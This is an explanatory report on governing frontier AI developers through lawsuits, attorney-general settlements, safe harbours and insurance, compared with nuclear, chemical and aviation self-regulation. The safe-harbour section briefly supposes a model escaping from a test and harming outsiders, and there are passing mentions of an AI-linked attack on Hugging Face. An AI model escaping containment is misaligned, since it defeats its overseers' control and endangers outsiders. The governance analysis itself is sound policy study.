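These suits treat a company's safety promises as claims that have to be true. If the suits succeed, developers could keep their promises or make fewer of them. Laws such as California's SB 53 limit the second response by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, although the companies still choose most of what they promise in it.

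Attorneys general had stronger leverage over OpenAI in 2025. A nonprofit controlled the company, and state attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is based, could have gone to court to oppose this. They agreed in October 2025 not to do so, on conditions. Delaware's terms included the following:

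- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive the information its directors get.
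- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not serve on the company's board.
- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Bonta also secured commitments on reducing risks to teenagers. Few outside interventions have changed a developer's internal governance as much as these terms. They strengthened the position of people who can say no, and the notice requirement makes it harder for managers to weaken that position quietly.

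However, they did not set a standard for how safe a model must be, and the committee's part-time directors still have to recognise a problem and act on it. The approach would be hard to repeat elsewhere because it relied on OpenAI's charitable origins and its wish to restructure. Google and Meta have no controlling charity for an attorney general to protect.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can investigate the whole industry. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

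The FTC can demand documents and testimony, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. Once a company is under a settlement order, however, violating that order carries penalties. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of an earlier privacy order. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board and accept regular outside assessments. A similar order could give an AI developer's safety committee legal backing, but an FTC inquiry may end without an order.

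### A safe harbour for certified developers

A safe harbour would use the threat of lawsuits to persuade developers to accept outside checks. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government license several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could opt in by meeting a body's safety standards and undergoing yearly audits. In return, they would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

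Ball compares developers to phone companies, which do not have to compensate the victims of fraud committed by phone. A developer would lose its protection from liability if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private body it was a client of lost its licence. Ball would also keep developers liable if a model escaped from a test and harmed outsiders, so the protection would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It also would not block claims under consumer protection law, the main basis of the attorneys general's suits.

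The strongest objection to a safe harbour is that victims, including people who never used the product, could lose their right to compensation because of a certificate the developer paid for. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reports that OpenAI asked a court in November to dismiss suits by survivors and victims' families over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Courts have not settled how far a developer should be liable for such crimes, and a safe harbour could end similar claims before they do.

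Litigants would also dispute the meaning of "misuse". OpenAI already uses the word to describe what Adam Raine did. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits, one for each estate, over a man who killed his mother and then himself. A badly drafted shield might bar the claim for the mother's estate while allowing the claim for her son's.

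Leicht raises different objections in *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch. A developer that thinks its next model will transform the world may not care much about future lawsuits, so it may not value protection from them. Offering that protection also works best while liability law is unpredictable, which gives supporters less reason to improve the law. And if officials leave governance to private bodies, government may lose the ability to intervene before a disaster. He would accept private governance only if the state also invested seriously in its own expertise.

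California's SB 813 began with a liability shield, but the version that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 makes an audit only one piece of evidence in court. This is a reasonable compromise because a careful developer gets some credit for passing, and a victim can still argue that the auditor missed something.

### Compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, objects to letting developers select and pay their verifiers. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. A verifier that approves a dangerous model may lose future business, but an insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay claims with its own capital.

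An insurer could inspect a developer's safeguards before selling it a policy, then charge more if they were weak or refuse cover. If developers needed insurance to operate, a refusal could stop a release without an order from a regulator. Premiums would also address part of Leicht's objection, because a developer would have to pay them now, whatever it believed about the future.

Insurers' main difficulty is pricing, because they have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. If one insurer puts the annual chance of a $10 billion claim at 0.01% and another at 1%, their fair premiums would be $1 million and $100 million. A developer would prefer the cheaper insurer, which might understand the risk less well. There are also too few frontier developers for insurers to spread the risk widely, and one flaw might cause claims against several of them at once.

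Insurers have been cautious so far. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

Supporters can reply that insurers can be useful without setting a precise price. Insurers already cover some rare risks by relying on engineers and computer models. An insurer that cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe may still know which of two developers has better controls. Compulsory cover could begin with harms that have some history, such as data theft and physical injury, and expand as insurers learn more.

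This reply is convincing for moderate losses but much less so for the trillion-dollar case. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 billion loses the same amount whether the harm is $10 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. Raising the limit would help only up to the amount the insurer could pay. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear power, where American operators must carry insurance and share some of the losses that exceed it. For AI, legislators would have to decide who pays above the limit and what safety requirements to impose in return.

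## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear operators have to help pay for one another's accidents. Since 1979 they have also inspected one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the kind of body that Leicht hopes AI developers will create. The chemical industry began its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. Each industry acted after a disaster had turned the public against all its companies, and each wrote its own standards. Nuclear reactors became much more reliable, but chemical companies that joined Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than those that stayed out.

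### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, were trying to clear a clogged pipe when water leaked into the air system that controlled some of the plant's valves. The valves closed, which probably stopped a pump. The physics publisher AIP, citing the official inquiry, reported that the same fault had occurred at least twice before and that the operator, Metropolitan Edison, had not corrected it. A relief valve then stuck open, and staff misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor's core melted, but little radiation escaped.

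President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* criticised both the company and its regulator. The commission thought that Metropolitan Edison's parent company had paid too little attention to the special management skills and extensive scientific support needed to run a reactor. The parent and its subsidiaries had also divided up decisions about the plant.

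One chapter, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, covers the federal agency (NRC) that licenses and inspects reactors. The agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety, and the commission found serious inadequacies in both its licensing and its inspections. For example, licence applicants had to analyse only accidents with a single failure, whereas two systems had failed independently at Three Mile Island.

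Metropolitan Edison's training for control room staff met the NRC's standards, but the commission found those standards "shallow", according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. The NRC proposed to fine the company $155,000, the most the law allowed. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), which reviewed eight investigations of the accident, noted that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant.

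The Kemeny Commission wanted to reform both nuclear companies and their regulator. It said that companies should remain responsible for safety in all circumstances, and that the regulator should set and enforce higher standards for plant management.

### How INPO works

The utilities that owned reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this an unusual step because the industry oversees INPO but also gave it ample authority to press individual companies to change. The report counts 27 INPO members, which commit to meeting the institute's performance objectives.

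INPO collects data on everything from individual components to unplanned events. Executives can use the data to compare reactors at the same station and to compare their plants with the rest of the industry, as INPO's Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO teams also visit each plant to watch people work. If the data or a visit shows a large enough gap between a plant's performance and the standard, INPO writes it up as an "area for improvement".

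INPO also gives each plant an overall rating, which it shares with the chief executives of the other companies but not with the public. An executive whose plant does badly therefore has to face competitors who know it and have reason to be annoyed. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, called the involvement of chief executives the key to INPO's success.

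Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth account of how the nuclear power industry changed. Rees interviewed well over a hundred people and concluded that self-regulation had been surprisingly successful. The operators were "hostages" because a serious accident at any one plant could ruin them all, so companies that would normally keep to themselves agreed to let others inspect their control rooms.

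Secrecy probably makes the inspections more candid, because staff can show a visiting engineer a mistake without it becoming public. But the public then has to rely on the industry's own account of how well each plant is doing. At least one outside body, the NRC, can read INPO's evaluations.

### Sharing the bill

The Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957, also gives operators a financial reason to watch each other. Each operator buys private insurance against claims from the public, up to a fixed amount. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to a maximum per reactor, no matter who caused it. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any remaining losses.

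Suppose, for illustration, that the maximum were $100 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe $1 billion for an accident at someone else's plant, while a careless company with a single reactor would owe the pool only $100 million. The careless company would also lose its reactor, so it would have a strong reason to avoid an accident. But the Act limits what it would pay the victims and gives the other owners a reason to check on it.

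Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, believes plant owners created INPO because the accident made them realise that they were insuring each other through their existing pool. He also claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney is opinionated and has a low view of the NRC, but a news report supports a milder version of this claim. Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference in deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. INPO membership is voluntary in law, but an operator that left could find insurance much more expensive or harder to get.

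### Peach Bottom

INPO's inspectors found serious problems at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, more than two years before it was shut down. The campaign group TMI-Alert has compiled a chronology from official documents and press reports. The group is hostile to the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, but much of its evidence is in INPO's own words.

In December 1984, an INPO evaluation found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding. A year later, INPO listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of which concerned staff performance. Its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chairman of Philadelphia Electric in January 1986 that standards at the plant were unacceptably low and would not improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the need for change.

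INPO did what its designers intended. It sent experts, found the problem and told the chairman, but the plant kept running and he kept his job.

The NRC had the power to close Peach Bottom but was slow to use it. One of its inspectors saw an operator dozing at the controls in 1985, but the agency did not charge the company with a violation. In June 1986, the NRC praised the staff's positive attitude to safety in a report. That same month, it fined the company $200,000 for errors with the reactor's control rods and complained of inattention to detail.

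On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down indefinitely. Operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and having rubber band fights.

INPO's criticism had more effect after that. INPO put the plant in its lowest category in September. In October it found that 22 of 23 technical drawings in one control room were out of date, and that management had still done little to hold anyone accountable. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a reorganisation, Pate wrote in January 1988 that the plan left the same ineffective managers in charge and would not change the company's culture. The company's president resigned within weeks, and the chairman retired in April. TMI-Alert attributes both departures to INPO's report.

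By August 1988, the shutdown had cost the company more than $90 million. The NRC then proposed a fine of $1.25 million. The shutdown, rather than the fine, made it expensive for the company to keep ignoring INPO.

Confidentiality also kept files on the recent investigations of the plant from the state government. Pennsylvania's governor tried for months to get them. In September 1988 the state ordered both Philadelphia Electric and INPO to hand them over, and the company appealed.

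### What the reactor record can prove

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time, according to Claims Journal. In the three years to 2010, the industry produced more than 90% of its maximum possible output. Camacho also cites 1998 research from MIT that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output.

These figures measure reliability, which is related to safety but not the same thing. A well-maintained reactor breaks down less often, so it runs for longer and gives its operators fewer emergencies to handle. But a company could raise output by postponing a necessary repair. The starting figure may also have been unusually low, because companies were making changes that the accident had prompted.

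Camacho notes that the country has not had a nuclear accident since 1979. This is weak evidence that the reform worked, because serious accidents are so rare that a clean record is quite likely with or without it. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of getting through 45 years without one would be about 41% (0.9998 to the power of 4,500). A reform that halved the risk would raise that chance to about 64%.

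INPO's effect is also hard to separate from other changes. Investigators had recommended a major reorganisation of the NRC, operators had learned from the accident, and some states later opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners another reason to keep reactors running. Researchers can't make the usual comparison between members and non-members, because every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution* gives this difficulty as a reason to study the chemical industry instead, where many companies never joined the programme.

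### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already losing public support, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between one chemical company and another, so a careful company could do little to restore its reputation by itself.

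The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to take part. Jennifer Nash, who studied industry codes like this one, observes that trade associations adopt them in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency plans. The codes prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

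Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the association. Nobody outside the company had to verify it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) names two problems that economists expect with such a scheme. One is adverse selection, where dirty companies join to improve their image. The other is moral hazard, where members make less effort because membership already protects them from criticism.

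### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested this with 1987 to 1996 data from 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Federal law requires such facilities to report how much they release of each listed toxic chemical. King and Lenox gave more weight to the more dangerous chemicals, so a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the least dangerous. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction.

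Members were dirtier than other companies of similar size in the same business, as adverse selection would predict. They were also larger and better known. Between 1990 and 1996, their relative performance improved more slowly than that of non-members.

The second result is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test depends mainly on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme had made things worse, but more confident that it had not helped.

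Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace, possibly because campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme. Lenox credited the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system.

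Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought King and Lenox had not properly accounted for companies choosing whether to join. If companies with stubborn pollution problems are keener to join, members will compare badly with non-members even if the programme reduces their pollution. The two economists therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. Suppose regulators in New Jersey press a company to clean up its plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, because it already has to do some of the work. If it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. Any change in the Louisiana plant's pollution is then more likely to come from the programme than from local pressure. This reasoning fails if the company transfers cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

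An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution per employee, with estimates ranging from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. In 2013, using a sample of 3,278 plants, the two economists estimated that membership in Responsible Care had raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset about four years of that decline.

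### Fewer accidents

Responsible Care did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction.

That reduction appears only after adjusting for the fact that companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join. Without the adjustment, members had more accidents than non-members. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reports that the result was significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and that there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. A different method, which matched each member's plant with a similar one outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100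 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate.

The economists attribute the difference to what each goal required and how companies benefited. Managers can often prevent accidents by paying more attention, and Responsible Care encouraged this by making chief executives sign reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. A company with fewer accidents also saves on insurance and legal claims, and workers themselves want to avoid getting hurt. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and because some of the chemicals were unregulated, emitting less of them did not necessarily save a company money.

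The same programme, with the same weak penalties, apparently worked for one goal and failed for the other. Peer pressure seems to have been enough where companies already had a good reason to improve and the law backed it up.

### Adding outside certification

The association redesigned Responsible Care in 2002 to require members to hire outside certifiers to check their headquarters and plants, although Quality Digest recounts that no company wanted another audit. Certification became mandatory in 2005.

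Two later studies found no improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared how accidents changed at members' and non-members' facilities before and after the certification requirement. In a sample of 1,136 facilities, they found no significant effect on how likely or severe accidents were. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a small benefit.

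The new rules did not add what the old codes lacked. Certifiers checked whether a company had the right management system, but a company can track its emissions well without reducing them.

### Why the results differed

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | One accident could stop the whole industry, and all owners help pay for it | One accident harms the whole industry's reputation |
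| Number of companies | 27 members, including every utility with a reactor | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 companies |
| Standards | INPO's performance objectives | Management practices, with targets that each company sets for itself |
| Who checks | Visiting teams, with continuous data | The company itself, later with outside certifiers |
| Penalties | A bad rating in front of other chief executives; trouble with insurers | Gentle peer pressure; no expulsions when King and Lenox wrote |
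| Regulator behind the scheme | NRC can read INPO's reports and close a plant | Government agencies enforce pollution and safety law, but not the industry's codes |

With only two industries and six differences between them, nobody can calculate how much each condition contributed. King and Lenox emphasise the regulator, citing Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a company that ignored INPO. They report that INPO twice chose to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and that one of those cases led to a shutdown. A trade association would struggle to impose such a penalty itself, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish each other.

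Peach Bottom supports this view, since the company's leaders left only after the NRC had closed the plant. But strong regulatory powers were not enough either. The NRC had them before Three Mile Island, and it praised Peach Bottom's staff nine months before it shut the plant. INPO had better information than the NRC but lacked its authority. When officials considered a version of INPO for offshore drilling in 2010, the co-chairman of the White House commission said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

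The two industries also differed in the kind of fate their companies shared. Chemical companies mainly shared a reputation, which they could protect by changing public opinion without changing their plants. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the creation of the new self-regulatory body. This was a success for the members, but it also gave them less reason to police each other.

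The number of companies probably mattered too, because 27 chief executives can know one another, while a company among 160 can more easily go unnoticed. Nuclear utilities also had less to lose by sharing what they knew, since government regulation limited competition between them when INPO began.

### The nuclear regulator since 2025

President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC in May 2025. Camacho reported in April 2026 that the agency, at the White House's direction, was cutting resources for oversight and increasing them for licensing. It also planned to inspect power plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justified many of these plans by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

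This is a change from the NRC's earlier practice. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the agency relied on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC sometimes didn't issue a warning if INPO had already sent one. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, says the agency has also delegated some of its authority over training to INPO.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close reactors, though it may well be better than the regulator at inspecting them. If the regulator makes fewer visits, it will depend more on INPO to tell it when a plant is in trouble.

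Some new companies are staying out of INPO. Of the nine new companies in an Energy Department pilot for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. INPO replies that the programme has 11 suppliers, that it is in contact with a dozen more companies, and that the two groups together make up most of the front-runners. Many of the newcomers are years away from producing electricity, so they may join later, especially if insurers insist.

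For now, the newcomers have less reason to join than the utilities had in 1979. A start-up that has never run a reactor has not seen INPO's benefits and has no existing plants to protect, though an accident at its first plant could hurt every established operator. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, says it is too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because it does not yet know how the NRC will oversee very small reactors.

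## Regulators that relied on the firms in aviation and offshore drilling

Federal officials have the power to ground an unsafe airliner or stop a dangerous offshore well. But before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Deepwater Horizon blowout, they relied on the companies they regulated for much of the information they needed to use that power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees certify large parts of Boeing's own designs. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, had few inspectors and took many of its technical standards from the oil industry.

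### How manufacturers' staff certify aircraft

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design, before airlines can fly a new model. Each plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate. Federal law allows the FAA to delegate much of the work behind both certificates, including tests and inspections, to qualified people outside the government.

The FAA had delegated certification work for decades, but in 2005 it gave manufacturers more authority through its Organization Designation Authorization programme, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Under this programme, a unit inside the company acts for the FAA. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that a design meets the rules, and the FAA then decides which approvals to delegate. For those, authorised representatives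 in the unit examine the evidence and decide whether the design complies. Boeing pays its representatives, but they are meant to put the FAA's interests first in this work.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The report presents the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of these staff were new to the work. They had to supervise Boeing's unit and also make the decisions that the FAA had not delegated.

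### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work because it gives them access to engineers they could not hire themselves. The people who design a flight control system also usually understand it better than an official who sees it for the first time in a certification document.

Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the certification work inside the agency would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency, and few critics wanted to end delegation entirely, but even a tenth as many new employees would have been many times the staff of the office supervising Boeing.

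Aviation also had a good safety record under delegation. In the years before the panel reported, about one in every 2.5 to 3 million airliner flights worldwide ended in a fatal crash. In the United States, only one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. This record doesn't show how much delegation contributed, since pilots, air traffic controllers and accident investigators had also improved safety. But it makes it hard to argue that letting companies check their own work always fails.

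The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, provided the regulator stays sufficiently involved. Some other authorities publish criteria for deciding what to examine themselves, such as whether a feature is critical, new or similar to something that has caused trouble before. The software behind the two crashes should have received close attention under those criteria. The panel could not tell how the FAA's office decided what to examine itself.

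### The software that officials did not understand

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

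The House investigation makes it possible to compare what Boeing's staff knew with what reached the FAA.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation and calls the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing shared the result |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system; an authorised representative agrees | No evidence that the representative shared the plan |
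| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speeds | Officials let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the redesign |
| June 2016 | A representative raises concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative does not pass them on |

The plan in the second row was meant to avoid "greater certification and training impact". Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

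The simulator result should have worried Boeing because its safety analysis assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser only about 1.1 degrees in that time, but it could move it about 2.4 degrees in nine seconds and then activate again. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the figure and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took much longer.

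The FAA at first kept responsibility for the key safety documents on MCAS but later delegated it to Boeing's unit. Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the expanded software. The safety analysis reached the agency only as a summary, and too late to influence the design. Other details were spread across several documents that went to different groups of officials. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, although this was a judgement about what officials would have done.

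Even Michael Teal, Boeing's chief engineer on the MAX, told investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken so long to respond.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered the software more than 20 times before the plane crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the problem but let the MAX keep flying. That December, the agency estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

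### Why the warnings stayed inside Boeing

Boeing's representatives noticed some of the danger. In 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. But they often had no duty to report such concerns to the FAA, and Boeing's procedures discouraged them from doing so. They first had to try to solve any problem within Boeing's unit. They could contact the FAA directly only to clarify technical questions about compliance, and then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation.

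In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Delegation gives a regulator access to a company's experts, but the regulator gains little if those experts cannot safely share what they know. OpenAI's evaluators faced a similar problem in 2026, when the company's staff became unsure what they were allowed to tell the evaluators.

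Sending more officials might not have been enough, because the FAA's managers sometimes overruled their own experts. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the lightning protection on Boeing's 787. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents did not expect the agency to address safety concerns. Among those who worked on aircraft certification, 56% thought outsiders had too much influence.

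The FAA's penalties were also small. In 2015, it settled 13 cases and investigations involving Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if the company broke the agreement. The initial payment was about 0.015% of the more than $80 billion in gross profit Boeing made over the period when most of the violations occurred. The agreement barred the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit from advocating for the company, but lower-level representatives still kept quiet about MCAS.

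Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's language is harsher than the international panel's, but the panel, which included FAA staff, agreed on the main points: the agency did not understand MCAS well enough, its office was probably short of experienced engineers, and Boeing's representatives showed signs of being under pressure.

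Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX complied with the agency's rules. If they were right, checking compliance more thoroughly would not have been enough to prevent the crashes, because some of the assumptions in the FAA's guidance were wrong.

### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed the conditions for both the FAA and the manufacturers.

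| Problem in the MAX case | Change at manufacturers | Change at the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives were under pressure | Supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties | Officials approve each new representative and provide advisers they can consult |
| Officials did not understand MCAS | Companies must disclose safety-critical information, including about software that moves flight controls without a pilot's command | The agency must review assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates decisions on new critical features |
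| Officials lacked expertise | | Congress authorised money to recruit engineers and other specialists |
| Managers put schedules ahead of safety | Manufacturers must adopt safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and reducing risks | An expert panel reviews manufacturers' safety culture and their certification units |

The law therefore combined internal and external reform, giving representatives more protection inside Boeing and an adviser to talk to at the FAA. Each change made the other more useful, because an adviser cannot act on a concern that an employee is too frightened to raise.

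The FAA did not finish its rule requiring safety management systems until April 2024, more than three years after Congress had asked for it, though Boeing had already started a voluntary system. The expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit in a way that gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate against representatives through decisions about pay and layoffs. The panel also found a disconnect between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

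### The door plug and the return of delegated powers

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody died. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, then closed it without putting the bolts back or recording the job.

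The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately. It also found that the FAA had not dealt effectively with repeated problems at the factory, even though the agency had known about such problems for years. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior Boeing factory supervisor, told the head of the 737 programme that pressure to meet the schedule was harming quality and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. According to Pierson, when he said the military would stop production over such problems, his boss replied that the military did not have to make a profit.

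The accident provides little evidence about whether the 2020 law improved the approval of new designs, because it was a manufacturing failure. It better illustrates the limits of replacing company inspectors with government ones. The FAA had resumed issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so its own staff had cleared the plane to fly. An interior panel hid the plug from anyone inspecting the finished plane. An official on the factory floor at the right moment, or a worker checking the records, might have noticed the missing bolts.

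After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to making 38 MAX planes a month and sent more inspectors to its factories. In September 2025, it proposed fines of about $3.1 million for hundreds of violations around the time of the accident. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The representative had found that the plane fell short, but managers were apparently still applying the kind of pressure the 2020 law had tried to stop.

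Later that month, the FAA (2025) said Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes, alternating weeks with the agency. Virginia Business' *FAA restores Boeing’s self-certification for 737 Max, 787* (2025) reported that the limit on production was still in force. The FAA (2026) returned certification of all planes of both types to Boeing from 20 July 2026, after finding over eight months that production quality was comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

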